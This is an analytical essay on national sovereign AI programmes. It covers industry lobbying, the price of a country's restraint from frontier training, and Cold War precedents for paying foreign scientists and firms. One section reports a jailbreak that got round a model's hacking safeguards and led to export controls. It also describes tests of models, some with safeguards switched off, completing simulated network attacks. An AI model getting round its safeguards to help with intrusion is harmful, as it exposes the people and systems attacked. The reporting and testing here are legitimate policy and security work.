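The comparison makes the letter's request look more excessive than it is, because £20 billion of support need not cost taxpayers £20 billion. Some of the co-investment would earn a return, and a procurement guarantee costs nothing extra if the government would have bought the same service at the same price anyway. If the whole sum went on contracts priced a tenth above what a competitive supplier would charge, the suppliers would earn rents of about £1.8 billion, which would give them a reason, beyond ordinary profit,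 to lobby for the support.

Cosine has a more direct interest than the rest. It is developing Lumen Sovereign, which it describes as Britain's first sovereign frontier model, and has gathered a coalition to help design the model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists BT, three large banks, BAE Systems, Babcock, the London Stock Exchange Group, PwC, Thales UK, Leonardo UK and Telefónica Tech. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) adds the consumer-health company Haleon, the company Era4 and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Vodafone's business arm joined later, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

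Four of the eight named signatories, counting Cosine, belonged to a group already working on a British model when they asked the government to fund British-led models. Telefónica Tech has since promoted its work with Cosine to government departments in *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, an article on the platform of the trade association techUK. The article concedes that many uses of AI do not need a sovereign model.

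Cosine's partners have committed to less than the list of names suggests. They signed memoranda of understanding to help set the model's security requirements and uses, which is a much smaller commitment than promising to buy it. The banks are also potential customers rather than suppliers. They might gain from a British model if American ones became unavailable, but they could equally lose from a rule requiring them to use a worse one.

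The British state provides the computing. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine will train Lumen Sovereign entirely on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, using time awarded through the Sovereign AI programme. A start-up can receive up to a million GPU hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

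A million GPU hours is not much for training a frontier model. Isambard-AI's chips can each do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. At 40 percent of that speed, a million hours would give about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Common estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, or 14 times as much. Unless Cosine has a much larger allocation or is building on someone else's model, "frontier" probably overstates what it is training. Using the full allocation would still exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so Britain could ask for compensation for giving up a model that was far from the frontier.

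When Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the Unit in April 2026, she said its investment committee chose companies "free from political interference". Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, also named its chair, James Wise, who comes from venture capital. An independent committee makes it harder for a minister to favour a particular firm, but the industry can still lobby for a bigger fund.

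Others have since asked for more. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, urged the chancellor to fund a sovereignty strategy in the next Budget and warned that Britain might become a "vassal state". IT Pro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* also reports that the government had just promised the programme another £60 million. Demand for national AI also comes from outside the firms that would be paid for it. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, had called in July for a sovereignty plan and more long-term investment, according to the same article.

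The firms also do not all want the same thing. Project SAIL, a taskforce backed by executives from Microsoft, Cisco, BT and the data-centre company Nscale, warned that "sovereign AI" was often just a marketing label. IT Pro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that the taskforce wanted an official definition that grades sovereignty separately for infrastructure, data, models and workloads. That would be sensible, since a tax office's records need more protection than a museum's chatbot. It would also suit Microsoft and Cisco, which might qualify for the lower grades but could not pass a test of British ownership.

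### Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia profits from a national AI programme when it sells the chips, whether or not the model is any good. It would also rather sell to 50 countries that each want their own cluster than to a few that rent computing to the rest. Nvidia's article *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* promotes British start-ups that train models on the company's hardware and describes its £2 billion investment in the country's start-ups. Nvidia is also an investor in Mistral, which borrowed money to buy Nvidia's chips.

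Other suppliers are doing much the same. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists a pledge of up to £2 billion over five years from the chip designer AMD and one of roughly £1.7 billion from the cloud company Nebius. BT and Nscale are building sovereign data centres on three BT sites. The university, which runs Isambard-AI and so also gains from the programme, says the corporate pledges may be a bigger signal than the public money. Such investments create local employers who would lose out if the programme ended, which gives a foreign supplier some domestic allies.

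The price formula needs one more term to include foreign suppliers. The social cost, C, excludes a domestic firm's rent, but it includes all of a foreign supplier's profit, because that money leaves the country. If the supplier earns a profit of s and the government gives that profit a weight of b, the reservation price becomes

R = pV − C + a·r + b·s.

In the earlier invented example, the domestic coalition added $6 billion to the price. If a foreign chip maker made $3 billion in profit from the programme and had a weight of 0.1, it would add another $0.3 billion. Foreign suppliers probably matter less than domestic ones in most countries because they have no voters there, but influential governments can back them, which would make b larger.

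In the dispute over European cloud services, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which hold over 70 percent of the European market, have lobbied against any rule that would exclude them from sovereign contracts, calling it discriminatory. European providers want a preference based on where a company has its headquarters, and they pressed harder for this after the Commission awarded a sovereign cloud contract to a joint venture involving Google. Silva reports that the Commission delayed its plans again in the spring of 2026, reportedly after the American ambassador warned that protectionist measures could threaten the EU's trade deal with the United States. In November, EU lawmakers were still pressing for the EU to rely less on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

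How hard these companies would resist restraint depends on its terms. A limit on training runs would still let them sell chips and cloud services for running existing models, but a cap on the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites, such as the draft treaty's cap of 16, would threaten most of their sales.

### The American champions

The US government has asked companies to organise. A July 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to software applications. Groups of companies had filed 78 applications by the end of June 2026, and the department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that 19 companies lead these consortia, with several leading more than one, and that selection does not include an export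 contract.

The US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* says that officials will advocate for the consortia abroad, process their export licences faster and give them priority access to federal finance. The Next Web's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) adds that American commercial diplomats will offer their packages to foreign buyers from a "menu".

The day before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) describes their purpose as winning foreign business from Chinese rivals, including by selling bundled packages. On 19 November the list was still only a report, and it may be largely the same as the export programme.

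Companies usually have to pay to organise, and some decide it isn't worth it. Here the government reduces the cost and rewards companies that organise. A consortium that forms to sell data centres in Jakarta can later lobby in Washington against a limit on training.

Optimistic estimates of p matter much less for a state whose companies have already reached the frontier, while the rents matter more because they are so large. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of political weight, about 0.02, added almost nothing to the price in the invented example. If American companies stood to lose $100 billion in rents from restraint, the same weight would add $2 billion to the price, on top of whatever the country thought the frontier itself was worth.

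The champions might still support restraint by other countries. If a laboratory in Paris or Seoul stopped training frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have more customers, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips. If the United States offered to pay other governments for restraint, some of its own champions would therefore be in favour and others against, while its diplomats would be abroad selling the computing that national programmes need.

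### What the records leave out

A meeting register shows that a company met officials, but it seldom shows what anyone said or what the minister would have done otherwise. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings about AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, but officials writing rules for an industry would need to meet its companies often even if they meant to ignore their wishes.

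Evidence of influence is stronger when a company's argument appears in the government's position soon afterwards, as Aleph Alpha's did in Germany. But American companies were making the same argument, and German ministers may already have believed it. Polu's remark about the French state is perhaps the strongest evidence, because he had no reason to embarrass the people who had invited him, though he may have overstated his own importance.

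Public letters are complete records of what their signatories asked for, but companies that can contact a minister directly may not need to write one. The public knows of Macron's offer to call French companies only because Huang described it on stage.

Records of this kind hardly exist for China or the Gulf states, where no independent group can publish ministers' diaries. State-owned companies such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN also have little reason to lobby in public. Their managers may press for more money as hard as Mensch does, but they would do it in board meetings and budget requests that outsiders never see. The evidence is therefore thinnest for some of the biggest spenders, including the United Arab Emirates, one of the two largest disclosed investors in sovereign AI.

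## Outside assessments: strategic need or lobbying

A firm that asks for public money may still be right that the country needs what it sells. Lobbying records show who wanted a national AI programme and what they stood to gain, but not whether the programme was worth having. Measuring how much a coalition raises a government's price for restraint requires knowing the price an unbiased government would ask, which nobody can observe. The best available substitute is the judgement of analysts who would get no money from the programme. In 2026, many of them were writing about the American order that cut off Claude Fable 5.

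### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards to limit its help with hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations had access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

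The reasons for the controls are still in dispute. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. It objected that the method amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. The company had a commercial reason to play the problem down. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report of this came from a single source.

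G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes America's allies as unsettled and the order as a boost to Europe's campaign for technological sovereignty. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said Washington should avoid "discriminatory" measures against its partners, according to Choi Won-jin's *G7 Leaders: "Trust Us and Open Up Mythos"*.

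At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to US AI models. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* attributes this to diplomats, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies. So the allies began by asking for the American models back, but this doesn't show that they had given up on building their own, because no other remedy was available within days.

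On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned to the public a few days later. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days and dates the return to 30 June, while Woodward and Rogoyski give 1 July.

The order did limited direct harm, since foreign users could switch to Anthropic's older models or its rivals' models. It mattered more as evidence of American behaviour. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because it may have reflected a real security concern, however badly handled. He may well be right about the motive, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because an ally can try to negotiate over a deliberate threat but has no obvious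 way to prevent another accident.

### What a country could lose

The case for a national frontier model is strongest in cyber security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tested AI models on a simulated attack against a company's network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65, so an attacker can try repeatedly. A defender who has lost access to the best models must look for the same weaknesses with a worse model.

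In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured how much worse that tool would be by comparing leading American models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was then the most capable with downloadable weights. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. On 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component, K3 never succeeded in running arbitrary code, while the most capable American models did so on about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe these tests, add that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

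The fallback could also disappear. A government can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but China could stop publishing new ones, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. One foreign government might then control both a dependent country's main supply and its fallback, which would give that country a reason to pay for its own model, even a worse one. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* predicts that countries will react this way if American controls are too strict, since an inferior alternative is better than nothing.

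The cyber argument has limits. The AI-run attacks seen so far have mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and similar lapses, and much defensive work does not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection per pound from basic infrastructure security than from training models.

More importantly, everything in this section so far concerns V, the value of being at the frontier, and has no bearing on p, the chance of getting there. An analyst can accept all of it and still advise against trying, because a country can badly need a frontier model and have almost no prospect of building one.

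### Leicht's case for a joint project

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers (countries with some weight in the world but no frontier developer), usually advises them against trying to build frontier systems. A few days after the cut-off, he set out what would change his mind in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). His argument assumes that no ally can rely on the United States, because a volatile presidency increasingly controls the frontier and Congress does not restrain it. It also assumes that the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. If both are true, a country without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, and it should pay for its own however much it costs.

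Leicht has doubts about both assumptions. Firms that copy the leaders cheaply may be good enough, and careful diplomacy may keep American models available. He also accepts that today's technical approach could fail, giving others a chance to catch up. But he thinks the evidence increasingly points to the worst case.

The two assumptions are probably connected, because the United States has more reason to withhold a decisive technology. This strengthens his argument. Suppose a government gives each assumption a 50 percent chance of being true. If they were unrelated, the chance that both are true would be 25 percent. But if the chance that the United States proves unreliable rises to 80 percent when the frontier is decisive, the chance that both are true is 40 percent.

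Even then, Leicht favours a joint project over a national one. He argues that no middle power could finance one alone or withstand American pressure to stop, which might extend to trade and military cooperation. He sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the likeliest partners, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join because they depend too much on American protection. The essay therefore offers little support for most sovereign AI programmes, which are national and far smaller than the project he describes.

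Leicht also expects the United States to try to break up a joint project by offering individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls, and he wonders whether Britain could refuse. If it could not, then even a government that accepted the strategic case would give way to a large enough offer, and Washington could make one. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, this would make leaving expensive, so Washington would have to offer each member more for its restraint.

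He invites readers to take the plan either as a serious proposal or as a demonstration that it could never work. The plan is an unusually useful baseline because it describes what a government would do if it fully believed the strategic case. A minister who says that national survival depends on a frontier model but funds only a few thousand chips either does not believe the claim or has not understood the cost.

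### The sceptics and their interests

In another essay, Leicht argues that middle powers should import frontier AI. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build it, he says, and their projects to catch up are aiming for the computing capacity America had a year ago. He recommends "compute for access", long-term agreements in which a country hosts data centres and the developer guarantees the government and local firms access to its models.

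He ranks the dangers of importing AI by severity. A supplier may raise prices, which a country can counter by making it easy to switch suppliers. It may ration access when computing power runs short, so a country should have several suppliers and some data centres of its own. The most severe danger is that the supplier cuts the country off entirely. He thinks nobody can remove that danger at a bearable cost, but allies could jointly keep a lesser developer such as Mistral in business as a reserve.

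He advises giving national champions limited support and never letting them distort other decisions. He sees a particular danger when a government takes AI seriously and has already put a few hundred million into a national model. The people running the project report that all is well, and admitting failure would look like a betrayal of local innovators, so the government waits another year. This would happen even if every engineer were honest. It also makes the minister a member of the coalition, because stopping would damage the minister's own reputation.

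Leicht discloses that he had recently co-written a report for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies. Advising those allies to import American AI suits that project. *The Moonshot* partly argues the opposite, so its concessions can carry a little more weight.

Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion from physical limits. The Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, and the leading laboratories are building gigawatt sites, which draw 200 times as much as Isambard-AI. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that Britain is buying the means to run and test models but not to reach parity at the frontier, and that its official documents don't claim otherwise. In their view, Britain still lacks an assurance that American models will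 remain available, and it can get one only through diplomacy.

The two declare no conflict of interest and no funding from outside their university. But they work on cyber security and applied AI, and they recommend more spending on cyber security, model testing and university education, so people in their position would benefit from their advice too. They published without peer review because the subject was changing quickly.

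The Tony Blair Institute also dismisses self-sufficiency, but it wants most countries to keep some computing power at home for critical work. One of its largest donors is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells that kind of computing, including Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud. The institute's advice may still be sound, but it has a conflict of interest.

The sceptics' agreement is also less independent than the number of publications suggests, because Woodward and Rogoyski take much of their evidence about national programmes from CNAS's index and the Tony Blair Institute. Even so, an advocate of American exports, two British academics and an institute with a cloud company's founder among its donors all think most countries have little chance of building a frontier model, though they would not all gain from the same policy. The more hopeful estimates tend to come from people inside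 a programme, such as South Korea's science minister.

A very low p therefore seems a reasonable baseline for most countries. V has no such baseline, because the same analysts take the danger of being cut off seriously but do not quantify it.

### Five tests

A negotiator can't read a minister's mind, but strategic need and lobbying should leave different traces in a programme:

| Question | If strategic need drives it | If a coalition drives it |
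| --- | --- | --- |
| When does spending rise? | After threats to supply | After requests from industry |
| Who sets the scale? | Security officials, from a task the model must do | Those who would receive the money |
| Where does the money go? | To the worst dependence | To members of the coalition |
| What follows a missed target? | New odds and perhaps a smaller budget | A larger budget with the same odds |
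| Did anyone cost cheaper routes? | Yes, and officials can explain the difference | No, or only as an afterthought |

Timing is the hardest of these to interpret, because industry also makes its requests after threats. It helps to find a threat that affected only some countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on exports of AI chips that gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped most other countries' imports. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect. If threats drive spending, the capped countries should have expanded their programmes faster than the 18. Of the two largest disclosed investors in sovereign AI, the United Arab Emirates was under the caps and Japan was among the 18. This is only a hint that something besides this threat mattered, but someone with CNAS's data could compare all the countries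 in its index.

British security officials would decide how good a model has to be by starting from a task, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do. The NCSC already runs tests that could supply such a standard. For Cosine's model, however, the company's industrial partners are helping to set the security requirements. Consulting them is not improper, since they know their own systems. But the word "frontier" comes from Cosine, and the government promises less in its documents.

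In June 2026 the White House told its security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. This directive gives some idea of what a national-security requirement looks like, and it did not call for a model of the government's own. Relying on outside suppliers is easier for a country whose companies already lead the field.

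The EU's InvestAI programme shows how a plan can be right about a dependence and still spend much of its money on other things. It aims to raise €200 billion and to start four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI processors. Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000, more than all five gigafactories would have combined. A serious attempt to build frontier models would probably concentrate the processors in one place. Spreading them across several sites makes sense for running existing models close to their users, which would have helped in June, and for giving several member states a share. Either way, Europe will import the processors, so the programme reduces Europe's dependence on American models more than on American chips.

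South Korea's government was already planning a far larger programme when the country's models missed their target. It does not necessarily fail the fourth test, because a missed target can be a good reason to spend more. If a small programme has no chance of success and a large one has a 3 percent chance of producing something worth $500 billion, it makes sense to spend up to $15 billion on the large one and nothing on the small one. A lobby would make the same argument whether or not it was true. The government can distinguish its case from lobbying by saying in advance which result would make it stop, since otherwise each failure can justify a larger attempt.

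Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the cheaper routes. They estimate tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for infrastructure to run borrowed models, under $10 million for a model adapted to the national language, and tens of millions a year for independent testing and training. A generous version might include $300 million of infrastructure, five national models at $5 million each and five years of testing at $50 million a year, for a total of $575 million. This is about a sixth of the $3.5 billion that South Korea set aside for its frontier programme in the 2027 budget.

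The comparison is a little unfair to South Korea. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 processors to run one copy, so the 10,000 that the ministry plans to buy could run about 150 copies if the frontier attempt failed. Part of the money would therefore buy the cheaper kind of security, and the attempt itself would cost less than the full budget. With this calculation, the ministry could explain to parliament what the remaining billions were for.

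### A real shock and a waiting coalition

The tests may give mixed results because strategic need and lobbying can both explain the same programme. Mistral published its 22 proposals two months before the United States cut off Fable, so the cutoff did not prompt them, but it was much easier to argue for them after June. Sagan's phrase for nuclear programmes, "solutions looking for a problem", fits the proposals well, except that this problem was real and had affected every user of the model.

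Other companies also made security arguments that matched their interests that summer. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models is dangerous. All of them sell or publish things that become more valuable when open models spread. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, were arguing the opposite in Washington the same week. Both sides could sincerely believe what they said. Woodward and Rogoyski, who sell neither kind of model, also want governments to keep open models in reserve.

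The price formula suggests that a more serious threat can increase the mark-up, because V and p are multiplied. In the earlier invented example, V was $500 billion and the coalition's experts persuaded the government that p was 0.05 when it was really 0.02. That exaggeration added $15 billion to the apparent value of the programme. If a shock like the Fable order raises V to $800 billion, the threat is real and the government is right to value independence more, but the same exaggeration of p now adds $24 billion.

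The effects of the shock can also outlast it. Fable was back within three weeks, but a data centre takes years to build, and by the time it opens, its staff, suppliers and local member of parliament have an interest in keeping it open. The rents would therefore remain even if the United States later became a dependable supplier and V fell as a result.

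## Evidence from past payments to scientists, laboratories and firms

Once a programme has staff and suppliers who depend on it, a foreign government that wants to limit it can offer them other work. The United States did this after the Cold War, first with Russian weapons scientists and then with a Ukrainian turbine factory. The grants to Russian scientists were meant to keep them from working for states such as Iran or North Korea, and Russia kept its nuclear arsenal throughout. Nobody paid a whole country to end a weapons programme in either case, but both cases still show where such money goes and how much the recipients' behaviour changes.

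### Grants for Russian weapons scientists

Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by the security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay weapons scientists for civilian research. A similar centre followed in Ukraine. In 1994 the US Department of Energy added its own scheme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP).

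In most early IPP projects, an American nuclear laboratory proposed civilian research and an institute in Russia or another former Soviet state did much of the work. The department funded 447 of these projects. It later limited its support to projects in which an American company shared the cost and hoped to sell the resulting technology. There were 479 of those by October 2007. The ISTC and two similar bodies paid the scientists' share tax-free into their personal bank accounts, so an institute's director could not simply keep it. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, provides these details.

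### The survey of 602 scientists

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes to find out whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. An earlier conference version, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, gives the sample as 602. Half had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied.

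About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest. With about 300 people in each group, this 13-point gap is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two shares imply 18.5 percent overall, a little below the 21 percent Ball gave in her lecture, so the figures may come from slightly different sets of answers.

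Selection is a more plausible explanation. Grants were not awarded at random, and the winners were probably better scientists with more Western contacts, who may never have wanted to move to North Korea. Ball and Gerber partly answer this by noting that winning a Russian grant also takes ability, yet Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. So ability alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though sympathy with the West still might. The most informative comparison would be with the applicants whom Western funders turned down, since they wanted the same money. But there were only about 72 of them, and Ball's figure of 25 percent combines them with the people who never applied.

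The survey also left out the scientists who mattered most, those who worked on nuclear weapons at the institutes of Russia's atomic energy ministry, MinAtom, because the ministry refused access. Ball found that scientists with a background in weapons research were no more or less willing to leave than others, which suggests that the result might extend to MinAtom's staff, but nobody could check this.

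The survey may also be biased. The ISTC programme paid for it to evaluate its own grants, and Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories that took part in IPP. Respondents who had received Western money had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

Saying that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from taking it. Schweitzer (2000) observed in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. For most of them, then, the alternative to weapons work was small trade or odd jobs. But a few defectors can do great harm. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information by himself, so halving the number of willing scientists need not halve the danger.

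A scientist could also help a foreign programme without leaving home, by teaching foreign students, and a grant that persuaded him to stay would not prevent this. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the problem was increasingly foreigners training at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

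### Who received the money

By April 2007 the Department of Energy claimed that IPP had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. The GAO doubted both numbers. Its auditors chose 207 of the 929 projects to cover a range of countries, laboratories and costs, and could establish who had been paid on 97 of them. Of the 6,453 people paid on those projects, 3,472, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out.

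That works out at about $5,000 for each person who claimed weapons experience and $2,900 for each person who did not, so the intended recipients got more, but not much more. Congress had told the department not to use any money available after fiscal year 1999 to pay people who had never worked on such weapons. The department's guidance called for only 60 percent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects did not meet even that standard.

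The sample was not random, so the 54 percent may not hold for the whole programme. People who claimed no weapons experience may also have had some. The Russian government refused to supply scientists' résumés, and three officials at American laboratories said that Russian law forbade them to ask about a person's background. Checking was also weak. The department approved a $1 million search for biologically active compounds with a list of 27 people, but 152 eventually received money from it. A Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers paid 24 people, only five of whom were among the 18 in the approved proposal.

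The auditors' most worrying finding was that 972 of the 6,453 people were born in 1970 or later and so had almost certainly never worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes interviewed told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, some of whom might otherwise have gone to the United States or another Western country. The grants kept these potential emigrants at institutes with weapons expertise, when their likely alternative was a job in the West that posed no threat to the United States.

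John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, said the audit raised the question of whether the programme had "perversely funded" a younger generation of weapons scientists, according to Bellona (2008), an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear affairs. Staff at Lawrence Livermore defended paying younger scientists, arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next, so the young are a risk too. Dingell and the Livermore staff could both be right, because a young physicist who learns the trade is a future risk, and paying the institute that teaches him helps it to keep teaching.

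According to Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, some institutes in the programme also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. A few members of Congress therefore asked whether American money was indirectly helping Iran. The grants paid for certain hours of a scientist's time, and the institute could sell the rest of its services to anyone.

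The job figures were also unreliable, because the department relied on what companies and institutes reported and had no independent check. It credited one Russian institute with 350 new jobs, but officials there told the auditors that only 160 people had been employed, mostly part-time. Even if all 2,790 reported jobs were real, they would amount to one for every six people paid.

The programme may still have been good value. If the grants caused the whole gap that Ball and Gerber found, then 100 grants left 13 fewer scientists willing to work for a hostile state. The average payment in the audited projects was about $3,900 a person, so dissuading each scientist would have cost about $30,000 in wages, plus equipment and administration. This estimate combines figures from two overlapping but different programmes, and its assumption about cause is generous. Still, a missile defence battery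 costs far more, and small payments were worth a lot to Russian physicists whose salaries had collapsed.

### A programme that could not stop

The Department of Energy had no plan for ending IPP. A senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency told the GAO that the programme was no longer relevant because the Russian economy was strong and the scientists were no longer a risk. The State Department, which paid the American share of the ISTC's costs, had criteria for when an institute should "graduate" from its support, such as whether it paid salaries regularly and attracted other funding. IPP was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered to have graduated.

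The department instead expanded IPP to Libya and Iraq and began using it to support an international plan for civilian nuclear power. In Libya, 97 percent of the money spent up to May 2007 stayed at the American laboratories, for managing and overseeing projects. In the former Soviet Union, the rules capped the laboratories' share at 35 percent.

American laboratories proposed the projects, reviewed each other's proposals and received up to a third of the budget. They therefore had much the same interest in continuing IPP as a weapons institute has in continuing its own programme. Several of their staff had built friendships with Russian colleagues over a decade and may simply have believed in the work. But a programme meant to buy out a foreign coalition now had a domestic coalition behind it, and the department rejected the auditors' advice to reconsider whether the programme was still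 needed.

Russia could also end such arrangements, because paying foreign scientists requires their government's continuing consent. A sister programme that tried to create jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities ended in September 2006 because the two governments had not renewed the agreement behind it. In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the ISTC, which later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

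### Turboatom and the Iranian reactor

Ukraine's withdrawal from the Bushehr project in 1998 is closer to a purchase of restraint, because a government gave up work that a domestic firm wanted. Turboatom, a factory in Kharkiv, was going to supply turbines as a subcontractor to Russia. The turbines would have generated electricity and were not part of the reactor, but the United States wanted to deny Iran all such help.

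*US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation* (Zaborsky, 1999) describes how President Leonid Kuchma promised the United States and Israel in April 1997 that Ukraine would not supply turbines for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant. The factories involved objected so strongly that he changed his mind in November, saying "we are looking for jobs for Ukrainian factories". American diplomats did not persuade him to renew his promise until March 1998.

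The United States used both offers and threats to get Ukraine to pull out of the Bushehr project. The offers included loans for small businesses, export credits, cooperation in space and an agreement that would let Ukraine buy American nuclear fuel and technology. Nuclear Engineering International's *Ukraine reluctantly pulls out of Bushehr* describes the main threat, the loss of half of the $220 million Ukraine received each year in American aid. On the other side, Russia promised credits to finish two Ukrainian reactors and warned that it might stop buying reactor parts from Ukrainian factories.

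The order was worth $45 million, and losing a single year's aid would have cost Ukraine more than twice as much, so the government had good reason to give way even without compensation. Turboatom, however, received none of that aid and simply lost the order. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kyiv’s Pullout from Bushehr Boomerangs in Kharkiv* reported that the company's managers accused Kuchma of "acting under U.S. pressure". It warned that their anger could lose his allies votes in the coming elections.

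Estimates of Turboatom's losses varied widely. Its managers said at once that Russia had promised later orders worth far more than $45 million. By December 1998, the Jamestown Foundation's *Kharkiv Initiative Gets Off the Ground* had put the lost revenue at nearly $100 million for Turboatom and other local factories. The Kyiv Post's *Turboatom fights for independence* reported that Ukrainian officials later put the loss at about $500 million, while American officials put it at no more than $50 million.

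As the bargaining theory predicts, a firm that hopes for compensation has an interest in claiming large losses. But the managers had some basis for their figure, because Russia and Iran had just agreed in principle to build two more reactors at Bushehr. The two countries did not build them in the years that followed, so paying the larger claims would have meant compensating Turboatom for orders that never came.

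Revenue also overstates the compensation the factory needed. Most of a $45 million order goes on steel, parts and wages that the workers might have earned on other jobs. If a fifth was profit or wages above what they could get elsewhere, the rent was $9 million. Work had hardly begun when Ukraine withdrew, so the factory had few sunk costs to recover. On that guess, a $9 million subsidy, or a comparable order from an American power company, would have left Turboatom no worse off.

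The United States offered the country more than that, but hardly any of it went to Turboatom:

| What the United States offered | Who stood to gain most | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help in attracting investors to Kharkiv | Turboatom and other local firms | Visits by officials and a trade newsletter by early 1999 |
| About $30 million for Ukraine's nuclear fuel sector | The company that runs Ukraine's reactors | Six American fuel assemblies on trial in 2005 |
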